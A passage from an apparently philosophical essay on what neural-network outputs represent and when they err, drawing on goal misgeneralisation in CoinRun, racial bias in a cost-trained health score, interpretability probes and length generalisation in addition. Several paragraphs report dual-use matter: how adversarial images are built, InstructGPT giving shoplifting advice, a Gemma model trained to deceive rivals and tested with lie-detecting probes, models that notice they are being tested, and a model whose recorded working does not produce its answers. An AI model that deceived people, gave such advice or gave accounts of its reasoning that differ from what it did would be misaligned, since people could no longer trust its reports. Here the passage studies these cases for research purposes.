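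For the bank, this could mean two outputs that both match the old labels, one rating freelancers with savings as high risk and the other rating them as low risk. An employee would check some of the files on which the outputs disagree and keep the output that gets those files right.

Armstrong and colleagues used their company's method to do something similar for CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 new levels without receiving any rewards, and the method produced two hypotheses about what had earned the rewards in training. One matched reaching the end of the level, and the other getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at a typical image for each. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for the standard agent. A version that pursued both hypotheses, without a person choosing between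 them, got it in 65.4 per cent.

One answer was enough because the method had reduced the possibilities to two. In the small classifier, 4,096 properties fit the labels, and narrowing them to one takes 12 yes-or-no answers, one for each unlabelled kind of applicant. Shah and colleagues consider keeping all the functions that fit and asking a person whenever their outputs differ, but note that this might require too many questions to be useful. The methods also can't separate properties that apply to the same available cases. If likely defaulters and people who worry assessors are the same people in all the bank's files, old and new, no pair of outputs will distinguish the two properties.

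The person who chooses relies on knowledge that isn't in the training data. Armstrong and colleagues' overseer picked the coin because the overseer already knew it was the point of the game. Fodor's objection to Dretske depended on animals that never appeared in the child's lessons. These methods introduce some of the missing cases and ask the teacher about them, so the teacher's intention plays a larger part in determining what the classifier represents.

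### Cost as a label for medical need

Laboratory researchers usually know which two properties they have confused, but hospitals and banks may not find out for years. Health systems in the United States use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and closer attention. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of about 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital.

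The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically considered everyone in the top 3 per cent for its programme. The purpose was to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the training label was the amount spent on each patient's care. The software did not use race as an input.

At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the hospital had chosen equally sick patients regardless of race, the Black share of those it selected automatically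 would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer worked with them on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84 per cent.

On the shared-property view, the original score represented cost, because the patients with high labels had all been expensive to treat but had not all been among the sickest. If so, the score was correct, and the hospital was wrong to treat it as a measure of illness.

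The coder-intention view gives no single answer, because billing systems recorded the costs and there was no coder. We could look instead to the engineers' intentions. They meant the label to mark cost, and on that reading the two views agree. But they chose it because they wanted to find people who needed care, and if that purpose settles what the score represents, the score was wrong about a great many Black patients. The injustice is the same on either reading, since sick people went without help. The readings differ over whether the manufacturer sold a faulty measure of need or the hospital misused a sound measure of cost, which could matter a good deal in a dispute between them.

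### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues published a study of networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify almost perfectly which of the two an image came from. Ranking the images by hospital alone would place a random pneumonia case above a random image without pneumonia about 86 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. By the same measure, a network trained on images from both hospitals scored 93 per cent on new images from those hospitals, but 82 per cent on images from a third.

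Shah and colleagues suggest describing such a network as having learned to detect the hospital instead of the disease. They compare it with a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies. Its training photographs showed wolves only in snow, and it learned to detect the snow.

For the X-rays, the coder-intention view implies that the output means pneumonia, since that is what the label was for. The shared-property view gives the same result if every image with the label really shows pneumonia, because the images then all share that property but were not all taken at Mount Sinai. On both views, the network would then be wrong when it marked healthy patients as ill because of where they were X-rayed. But roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia images did come from Mount Sinai. If we allow for mislabelled images by requiring only that almost all the images share the property, "taken at Mount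 Sinai" also becomes a candidate.

The comparison with snow may also be misleading. If a doctor knew that a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, and hardly any from the other, they would reasonably take that into account when reading an unclear image. Likewise, the network's output could be about pneumonia in every case, with the hospital as part of the evidence. That evidence was poor for X-rays from a third hospital, but an output based on poor evidence can still be about pneumonia.

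### Loans that the bank never made

Lenders have missing labels as well as misleading ones. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its default records leave out everyone it refused. Credit analysts call the attempt to fill this gap "reject inference."

Suppose 1,000 freelancers apply for loans. The bank lends to 100 of them, who have each brought a letter from a steady client, and five default. Of the 900 it refuses, 270 would have defaulted. The letters aren't in the computer files, so a network trained on the loan records learns that freelancers default 5 per cent of the time, although the rate for all 1,000 would have been 27.5 per cent. If the bank lets the network decide, without asking for letters, it will lend to many people who can't repay.

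The network's output of 5 per cent is about right for freelancers whom the old staff would have approved, but far too low for freelancers in general. Everyone in the records had been approved, whether they defaulted or not, so the cases that share a label fit either reading of the output, as a forecast for approved customers or for all applicants. The shared-property view gives no way to choose between these readings. On the coder-intention view, the right reading depends on what the engineer intended. The network is badly wrong about freelancers if the engineer wanted a forecast for every applicant, but accurate if the engineer wanted to forecast losses among existing customers. In the second case, the mistake was the bank's, because it used the network for a different purpose.

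In CoinRun, the researchers could add the missing cases by moving the coin. To get its missing cases, the bank would have to lend to some of the people it normally refuses and see who repaid. Until it does, "would have defaulted" describes loans that were never made, so no label in the bank's files can be right or wrong about them.

### An answer that the labellers never saw

Experiments can show what a network does when two properties that coincided in training no longer do, but whether it has made a mistake still depends on which property its output represents. Mistakes seem easy to identify in CoinRun, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and had written a reward for doing so. Shah and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which they couldn't decide whether the training had gone wrong.

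OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model, on people's judgments of its answers to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it replied with detailed advice, including bribing an employee and switching bar codes. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training included few harmful questions. If so, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful" would both have fitted the judgments, and the model learned the wrong one.

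But OpenAI had told its labellers during training to put helpfulness ahead of the other two aims, so the labellers may have preferred the shoplifting advice to a polite refusal. In that case the model did what its training rewarded, and the fault was in the instructions to the labellers. To decide between these explanations, we would have to know how the labellers would have judged an answer they may never have seen. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some labellers had preferred the harmful answer to such questions and others had not. Shah and colleagues concluded that the case was still unclear.

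Lucie's case has the same structure if the old files included no freelancers. If half of the assessors would have marked her file "high risk" and half "low risk", their labels wouldn't settle whether SmartCredit is wrong about her, even if we knew how each would have marked it.

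## Whether the property can be found inside the network

If the labels don't settle whether SmartCredit is wrong about Lucie, we could examine the network. An engineer can record the number that every neuron produces for her file, change any of those numbers and rerun the rest of the calculation, which nobody can do with a brain. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain in human terms what networks do, have used this method to find internal states that seem to stand for particular things, such as a bridge or a piece on a game board. If they found a state in SmartCredit that stood for the risk of default, it might help us decide whether SmartCredit is wrong about Lucie.

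### The value of a coin

Cappelen and Dever think the content of a network's output has to be explained by the network's surroundings rather than its parts. They call this kind of explanation horizontal, and an explanation by a thing's parts vertical. They compare looking inside the network to looking for the value of a coin in its atoms. A chemist could learn everything about the metal in a one-euro coin without learning what the coin would buy, because its value depends on who issued it and what shopkeepers accept.

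They also allow that the internal state may help settle which property a network represents. A vending machine, for example, can't check who issued a coin, but it can test the coin's weight and metal, which are good evidence of the issuer because the mint always uses the same ones. A network's weights are likewise the result of its history. If an engineer found that nothing in SmartCredit varied with an applicant's occupation, that would be a reason to doubt that training had tied the output to being a freelancer. Internal facts could therefore be evidence about content even if they don't determine it.

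### Evidence without content

Perhaps there is no content to find, inside the network or outside it. Cappelen and Dever discuss this view of a network that detects stop signs. The output "stop sign" would be evidence of a stop sign, as smoke is evidence of fire, but it wouldn't be about anything.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 road photographs show a stop sign, and the network outputs "stop sign" for 95 of those and for 50 of the others. When it gives that output, the chance that the photograph shows a stop sign is 95 in 145, or about 66 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a photograph picked at random. A driver could use this fact without any theory of meaning. Smoke without fire isn't a mistake, and on this view the 50 false alarms aren't mistakes by the network either. Only a person who drew the wrong conclusion from a false alarm would be mistaken. Similarly, Lucie could complain about the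 bank's staff, but she couldn't complain that SmartCredit was wrong about her.

Cappelen and Dever reply that the network may detect only some complex structural property of images, S, that happened to match stop signs in training. The output would then be evidence of S, and of stop signs only where the two still went together. They support this with adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to change a network's output. Just as engineers calculate how the penalty varies with each weight during training, an attacker can calculate how the output varies with each pixel, then adjust every pixel a little to push the output the way they want. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high contains about 150,000 numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. People still see a stop sign in the altered picture, but the network may classify it as something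 else.

A supporter of the evidence view can answer that smoke machines don't stop smoke from being evidence of fire in ordinary conditions. An engineer who retrains the detector after an attack could be improving an instrument, as a chemist might improve a test paper, without supposing that any of its outputs were false. So adversarial images don't refute the view, but anyone who holds it can't say that the network got the altered picture wrong.

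Later research casts doubt on the suggestion that S merely happened to match. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial images to patterns that people can't make sense of but that predict the category well, and find such patterns throughout standard datasets. In one experiment, they altered pictures until a network put them in the wrong category, then labelled them with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, although every label in its training data looked wrong to people.

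*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, a 2023 reply, questions how useful these patterns are. They were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image, whereas the features that people can see remained useful. This suggests that the patterns are partly shortcuts suited to training on labels. They are still real regularities in photographs, because a coincidence confined to one training set would not have helped the new network with fresh pictures.

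This makes the evidence view more attractive, since a driver can rely on S in ordinary traffic, and the shared-property view harder to defend. If photographs of stop signs share S, then the output may represent S just as plausibly as it represents being a stop sign. If it represents S, giving that output for an adversarial image that has S would not be an error.

### Information and use

Philosophers have proposed conditions under which an internal state represents something. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides most of these into information conditions and use conditions. On an information condition, a state represents cats if it correlates with cats in the relevant circumstances. On a use condition, it represents cats if it leads to further processing and behaviour directed at cats.

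Chalmers describes an experiment that tests both whether a network's activity carries information about a property and whether the network uses that information. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. They recorded its activity and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from it whether squares held black or white tiles. The probe's success showed that the activity carried information about the board. They then altered the activity to match a white tile on a square that had a black one, and the network chose moves that suited a white tile. This second step matters because activity can carry information that the network never uses.

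In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used an automatic method to break down the activity of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet into 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. One unit responded strongly to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified the unit, Claude kept talking about the bridge. The unit seems to meet both conditions. But Chalmers points out that other bridges can activate it too. These responses are errors if the unit represents the Golden Gate Bridge, but not if it represents a wider class of bridges. Neither the correlation nor the effect of amplification shows which it represents, so the disjunction problem remains.

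Chalmers doesn't expect either condition to give a complete theory. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves the content indeterminate. He also notes that the "relevant conditions" for a correlation may be those of training. If so, we can't apply even the information condition by looking only at the finished network.

Jacqueline Harding turned these ideas into tests for language models in 2023 and added the condition that a state must be able to misrepresent. A researcher would first use a probe to check that the state carries information about a property, then alter that information and check that performance on the task changes as expected. The researcher would also look for cases where a wrong value in the state causes a wrong output.

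It is difficult to alter one piece of information without altering another. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, report Harding's argument that one popular method of erasing information can't separate the property a researcher has in mind from another that accompanies it. In SmartCredit, for example, erasing the information that an applicant is a freelancer might also erase the information that their income is irregular. If the score then changed, we wouldn't know which of the two had affected it.

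The third condition is also disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. In *Use and usability* (2026), whether a state misrepresents depends on what task we assume, or on what form the information must take to be usable. If we count only information that a linear probe can extract, we can say that the state misrepresents wherever the best such probe goes wrong. A more powerful probe might extract the right answer from the same state, but using it would change our assumption about who or what reads the numbers inside the network, without changing the numbers.

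### Comparing a network with a simpler model

Testing one state at a time doesn't show how a network's states work together. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a way to compare a whole network with a simpler model. Its example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of items, such as two shapes and two faces. The right answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise.

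A simple model of the task checks whether the shapes match, checks whether the faces match, and answers "yes" if the two results agree. To test whether a network works this way, researchers first propose which neurons correspond to each check. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons correspond to the check on the faces, because they hold equal numbers exactly when the faces match.

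The researchers then run the network on a diamond, a square and two smiling faces. Only the faces match, so the answer is "no". They run it again with one smiling face and one frowning face, and record the numbers in the two neurons. Finally, they rerun the first input, replacing the numbers in those neurons with the recorded ones. In the simple model, this corresponds to changing the result for the faces to "different". Both pairs now count as different, so the answer should become "yes". If the network's answers change as the model predicts for all such swaps, the model is a causal abstraction of the network.

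In trained networks, the parts of the model rarely match individual neurons. In earlier experiments that Geiger and colleagues discuss, researchers could not find such a match in a network that had learned the task. They succeeded after a rotation, which means measuring combinations of neurons instead of each neuron separately. For example, the difference between two neurons might track whether the faces match, even if neither neuron does so alone.

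Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if researchers may combine neurons in any way, then under fairly mild conditions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. This is close to Kripke's point that a machine's physical properties don't determine which function it computes. The combinations used in the proof are contrived, and Sutter and colleagues found them very hard to learn in practice. Allowing only rotations avoids the problem, but then we need a reason to prefer rotations.

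Geiger and colleagues look for that reason in prediction. A child who has really learned to check whether things match should also succeed with pairs of arrows that point up or down. Similarly, a simple model that matches a network well should help researchers predict what the network will do with inputs they haven't tried. This is a sensible standard for explanations, but a prediction that a network will keep treating freelancers as high risk can be accurate whether or not the network is wrong about them.

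The method also has trouble with errors. Suppose a network follows the simple model except that it treats one particular pair of different faces as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents those faces. But a second model, which checks whether the faces are "the same, or this particular pair", matches the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues recognise that we can speak of error only if we prefer the less accurate model. They suggest two possible reasons to prefer it. It may be simpler, or some larger system may treat the network's answer as a mistake and tend to correct it. The first reason resembles Lewis's appeal to natural properties, and the second, which depends on what happens outside the network, resembles Buckner's theory of future learning.

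Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, such as "smiling face" and "yes", and use these to work out what the states in between represent. This creates a further difficulty for SmartCredit, because for Lucie the meaning of the output is in question.

### Probes as classifiers

Much of this research relies on probes, which are also classifiers trained on labels. To look for information about truth in a language model, researchers give it sentences that people have labelled true or false, record the activity in one of its layers, and train a probe to predict each label from that activity. The simplest kind of probe works like a single artificial neuron with an S-shaped curve. For example, if two neurons in the layer produce 2 and −1, and the probe has weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the total is 1.5, which the curve turns into a probability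 of 0.82 that the sentence is labelled true. Training sets the probe's weights to fit the labels, as it did for SmartCredit, so the questions we asked about SmartCredit also apply to the probe.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe of this kind and said they aimed to extract a language model's internal belief. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes and found that they generalised badly, for example to sentences containing "not". They also objected that a probe might detect another property that usually accompanies truth, such as being commonly believed, and that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it. As Williams and colleagues recount, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with better sets of sentences and interventions that showed the states affected the model's outputs.

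Suppose the training set consists of 1,000 sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". If most people believe all of the true ones and none of the false ones, "true" and "commonly believed" fit every label. The researchers could add 20 popular misconceptions, such as that bats are blind, and label them false. A probe that detected common belief would get those 20 wrong but still match about 98 per cent of all the labels. Even a probe that fitted every label might be detecting what the labeller believes. Like Pat, the labeller means to mark one property but sometimes marks another, because a labeller who believes a false sentence will label it "true".

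Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested truth probes on false claims that people once believed, such as that a luminous ether carries light waves. They scaled the probe's scores so that false sentences averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After they trained the language model Llama 3.3 to play historical figures such as Darwin, these claims scored 0.43 on average, only 0.05 more than before. They conclude that this kind of role-play changes what the model says without much changing what it represents as true.

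But the same figures imply that the claims scored about 0.38 before the role-play, well above the average for false sentences. The model may have been less sure about them. Or the probe may partly detect whether people have often asserted something, and the score would then reflect the many old books that treat the ether as real. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or how likely a sentence is to appear, rather than belief.

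A simpler experiment separates the candidates completely. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave language models a secret value, 0 or 1, which they were supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true value and the prescribed answer are therefore always opposite with a rival but always the same with an ally, so a probe trained only on allies gets the same labels whichever of the two it is meant to detect. Jayabahu measured how often each probe scored a case where the value was 1 above a case where it was 0. Guessing would give a result of 0.5.

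In a version of the model Gemma that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, the probe trained on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, almost perfectly backwards. Someone who took it for a truth probe might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth. But the same probe scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000, so the true value could still be read from the model's activity. (This probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have been reading a copy of the value from the prompt.)

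The probes trained on allies didn't all behave the same way. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, these probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In a version of Llama, Jayabahu compared two probes trained on allies with different wordings of the instructions. Tested on one of these wordings, both were right about every ally, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rivals. Jayabahu had no reason to prefer either probe from the results on allies alone. Adding rivals to the training set rules out the prescribed answer, but only because Jayabahu had already thought of that possibility and knew the true value in each case.

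Some tests deliberately use only cases in which two properties coincide. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests whether probes can detect lies, defines a model's default belief as the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant. It samples five answers to each question and discards the questions on which the model's default answer is false. This makes sense if the aim is to see whether probes can recover what a model knows while it plays a character who denies it. But on the remaining questions, the true answer is always the model's default answer, so a successful probe could be detecting either truth or what the model says by default.

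Probes trained on different data may also find different properties. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier evidence that signals of truthfulness carry over poorly from one dataset to another, as we would expect if each probe had found something that matched the truth only in its own training set. Landau and Keren describe a recent proof that larger models have more chance matches of this kind between their activity and any property researchers look for.

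Interventions help, but they can also fail to separate two properties. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a method that doesn't use labels. One copy of a language model turns internal activity into an English description, and another copy turns the description back into activity. Training rewards the two copies when the reconstructed activity is close to the original. Some descriptions included the claim that a model believed it was being tested. The method's developers checked this by making prompts more or less realistic and by altering the activity directly, and their measure changed as they expected.

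Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would have responded to those changes in the same way. The interventions show that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they don't show that the model believes it is being tested. The English description doesn't show this either, because it only has to contain enough information to rebuild the activity. A false description can do that, just as "the man drinking champagne" can help someone find a man who is drinking water.

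### Whether the two approaches conflict

Francesco Lässig's *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer to finding content inside a network without relying on its history. Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, hid which output neuron stood for which digit, and tried to recover this from the connections alone. He measured how similar each output neuron's weights were to those of the others, averaged these similarities over five reference networks, and looked for which of the 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten neurons best matched the average. This identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In networks trained in the ordinary way, it identified 38 per cent, compared with 10 per cent by chance, although both kinds recognised digits about equally well.

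This shows that we can learn a good deal about an output neuron's role from its connections, more than the comparison with a coin's atoms suggests. But Lässig already knew which neuron stood for which digit in the reference networks. If someone had swapped the names "3" and "8" in all of them, the method would have swapped them in the test networks too. We also can't tell from the connections whether a neuron represents threes or images a labeller would call threes, because training on the same labels would produce the same connections.

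Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries the content, from the content itself. Finding a vehicle doesn't settle its content, but this is easy to miss because interpretability researchers often call both "features". Experiments with probes and interventions are good at finding vehicles and showing what they do. Cappelen and Dever's claim is about what gives those vehicles their content, so most of the experiments don't contradict it.

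Chalmers mostly agrees with them. He thinks that if externalism is right, what an AI system represents probably depends on its environment as well as its internal structure, so an interpreter would need to know about both. He adds that mental states also have narrow content, which depends only on what is inside, and that this may be enough for many purposes. An interpreter could replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". For SmartCredit, the narrow content of "high risk" might be something like "an applicant with this pattern of income, debts and missed payments". That could help an engineer predict its outputs. But if the pattern is whatever leads SmartCredit to output "high risk", Lucie fits it, and she can't use it to show that the output is wrong.

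Internal evidence can still rule out some candidates. If no state in SmartCredit carries information about who speculates in bitcoin, it would be odd to say that training had anchored the output to being "a speculator, or a high-risk person who isn't one". On a strict coder-intention view, even this evidence can't rule out a candidate, because a coder who labels by tossing a coin can still make the output mean high risk. The two approaches therefore conflict if the coder's intention is enough by itself. They fit together better if an output can represent only a property that the network has learned something about, and its history or use determines which of the remaining properties it represents.

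Suppose the bank's engineers find two directions in SmartCredit's activity, one that tracks actual default and one that tracks what assessors think. Shifting Lucie's file along the first direction changes her score by 10 points, and shifting it along the second changes it by 120. This would be good evidence that SmartCredit relies mainly on information about assessors' opinions, but two different accounts of what it represents would both predict the 120-point change. SmartCredit could represent assessors' opinions and be right about Lucie. Or it could represent the risk of default, use assessors' opinions as evidence of it, and be wrong about her, just as a network that relies on the hospital's identity could still be wrong about pneumonia.

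## Testing whether a network follows a rule beyond its training data

Lucie's case is difficult partly because people at the bank may not agree on the right output for her. Addition is easier because everyone accepts that 68 + 57 is 125. Researchers can give a network sums of any length, mark its answers, and try to find out whether it has learned to add or has learned something else that gives the same answers in training.

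### The quus argument applied to language models

In Kripke's argument, Jones's past sums fit both addition and quus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, give a language model's training data the same role. Engineers often look for evidence of a rule in out-of-distribution tests, which use inputs that differ in kind from those in training, such as longer numbers. But every test is finite, so if a model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits adds 25-digit numbers correctly, its answers still fit a function that departs from addition at 26 digits. Barman and colleagues conclude that passing such tests does not establish that a model has learned a rule.

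Someone might object that training gives a model a disposition, because it fixes what the model would output for inputs it has never received. Like Kripke, Barman and colleagues ask what makes this a disposition to add. They also ask why anyone should expect new inputs to follow the pattern of the old ones, but that question is closer to Hume's problem, which they want to keep separate from their argument.

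Engineers could also build in a bias towards the right rule. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can in principle carry out any computation, so someone could choose weights that make a transformer add. Barman and colleagues reply that this shows only that a transformer can hold a program, not that it can learn a rule from examples.

A more technical objection comes from the theory of learning in the limit, which studies learners who revise their guesses as examples arrive. Suppose a learner must decide whether every number in an endless sequence is positive. It guesses "yes" and switches to "no" at the first negative number. It changes its guess at most once, and the guess is eventually right and stays right, though the learner may never be able to tell that it has reached that point. So finite evidence can lead to a true general belief. But this assumes that "positive"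 keeps its meaning as the sequence grows, which is what the sceptic questions.

Kripke's own answer relies on a community whose members keep correcting one another. Barman and colleagues think this answer helps less with a model than with a person, because a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgments and nobody corrects the model during the test.

Their argument is a good reason to be cautious about successes, but they also use it to explain failures. They write that a model that has learned only the regularities of its training data will collapse on longer sums "as the plus/quus problem predicts". That prediction doesn't follow from Kripke's argument, since the sceptic never doubts that Jones will answer 125, and only experiments can show whether a network fails on longer sums.

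### Longer sums

Barman and colleagues trained several small language models to add, then tested them on numbers longer than any in their training. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. They also tried two aids, one that added information about each number's size and digits to the model's input and training, and another that marked each digit's column. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

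| Model and longest numbers in training | Help | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | none | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | number information | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | none | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | number information | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | column markers | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

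The column markers contain nothing about carrying, but they helped most with the longest numbers. Other researchers have gone much further with similar methods. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists a network that trained on 20-digit addition and then got 97.9 per cent of 100-digit sums right, so the collapse is avoidable, at least up to that length. Barman and colleagues accept that such help works, but argue that the added structure, rather than the examples, determines what the network does beyond its training data. The sceptic could also reply that 100 digits is still a finite length.

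### Forming a general function and applying it

Barman and colleagues also tested whether models can derive a general formula from a particular problem and then apply it. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day. She eats three, uses four for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to label these quantities a, b, c and d and write a formula for her daily income. The correct formula is (a − b − c) × d. The model then applies its formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is $3,485.

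The researchers gave 214 such pairs to ten models, the largest with 70 billion weights. When Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the second problem directly, they scored 91.6 and 90.2 per cent. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent, a large difference that their nearly equal direct scores did not show.

The researchers then used numbers of up to 13 digits. Of the 191 correct formulas Qwen3-32B had written, it applied 181 correctly to the original numbers but only 90 to the larger ones. Llama-3.1-70B's score for applying its formulas fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, although it still wrote more than 85 per cent of the formulas correctly. These models seem to have had the right function but failed at the arithmetic. When the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the large numbers already matched to their variables, but no formula, it scored 45.3 per cent, about the same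 as the 43.5 per cent it scored with its formula.

In another test, the researchers gave a model a geometrical rule, such as the condition for three points to lie on a line, and asked whether it held for particular points. The correct answer to half of the 500 questions was "yes", so a model could score about 50 per cent by guessing. The researchers therefore checked the working of every correct answer.

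| Model | Correct answer (%) | Correct answer with sound working (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 37.2 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22.2 | 3.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.8 | 0.2 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.6 | 0.0 |

In the last experiment, models had to add two numbers by repeating one fixed step and recording every stage. The step was to add the last digits and any carry, write down the resulting digit, and remove the last digits. As the numbers grew from five to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 90 to 39 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B's from 82 to zero.

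Many of the correct sums did not come from the rule. For 55,900 + 40,560, the stages that Qwen3-32B recorded lead to 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its recorded stages. Someone who marked only the final answers would have concluded that the model followed the rule, when it mostly had not.

None of the ten models was among the most capable of late 2026, and the researchers had switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning. The results therefore provide little evidence about what the best models can do, but they include clear successes and failures that can be interpreted.

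### A different rule, or the same rule badly carried out

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that any score below 100 per cent proves that a network has not learned addition at all, because a child who understands addition doesn't occasionally answer 5 to 2 + 2. But by this standard hardly anybody has learned to add, since children who understand addition still make mistakes in long sums, and so do accountants. Smith, who forgets to carry, may still mean addition by "plus".

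Barman and colleagues are more lenient. They think a network that had learned the rule might get gradually worse as sums get longer, because of limited memory or precision, but would not fail suddenly. If a network adds each column correctly 99 times in 100 and its slips are independent, it will get about 82 per cent of 20-digit sums and 37 per cent of 100-digit sums right while following the same rule. The unaided Llama model's scores don't fit this pattern. At the slip rate that explains its 94 per cent in training, it would have got about nine in ten of the slightly longer sums right. It got one in a thousand right, so something must have changed at the edge of its training range.

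A network that fails on inputs beyond its training data may still have been following the rule. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display fails completely on nine-digit numbers, but we still say that it adds.

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, separated several causes of failure outside the training data in a very small network. The network trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056, and got 92 per cent right. When Shintani added a zero to the front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, it got fewer than one in a thousand right. The numbers were the same, so the network had apparently failed to identify the place value of each digit in the new layout.

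Training on both layouts reduced this problem and revealed another. When two numbers below 100 are added, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 if it doesn't. Both "write the hundreds digit" and "write 1 if the tens column carried, otherwise 0" fit all 10,000 examples. The two rules differ on 241 + 320, where the hundreds digit is 5 but nothing carries. On larger numbers, the network strongly favoured the digit given by the carry rule. Adding examples that separated the two rules reversed this preference, but repeating the same amount of old data did not.

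This is very close to quus, since the network had continued its examples in a way that fitted all of them but wasn't addition. It seems to have learned a different rule. After Shintani corrected this, the network often got the first digits right and the last ones wrong, which looks more like bad execution. A single score for three-digit addition would have combined all these failures.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in a larger model, Qwen3-4B, that look like bad execution from the start. In 123 + 392 + 136, the units add up to 11 and the tens to 14. Together they add 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, so the carry is the whole part, 1. The model's internal activity seems to contain a continuous estimate of this figure. If the true figure in another sum is 1.98 and a little noise pushes the estimate above 2, the model carries 2 instead of 1,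 and the hundreds digit comes out one too high. Errors were most common near these thresholds. Probes could often recover the right digit when the output was wrong, and the researchers could correct many of the mistakes by checking two internal signals against each other.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a multiplication network whose score rose from 1 to 89 per cent when a space was put between the digits, so its performance depended heavily on layout. Its remaining errors were nearly always off by one, as we would expect from this account of carrying.

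### When short lists determine long ones

For some functions on lists, the question of which continuation is right has a precise answer. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Owen Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that give the same result whether we remove certain values from a list before or after applying the function. Reversing a list is one example. If we remove the 2 from [1, 2, 3], we get [3, 1] whether we remove it before or after reversing the list.

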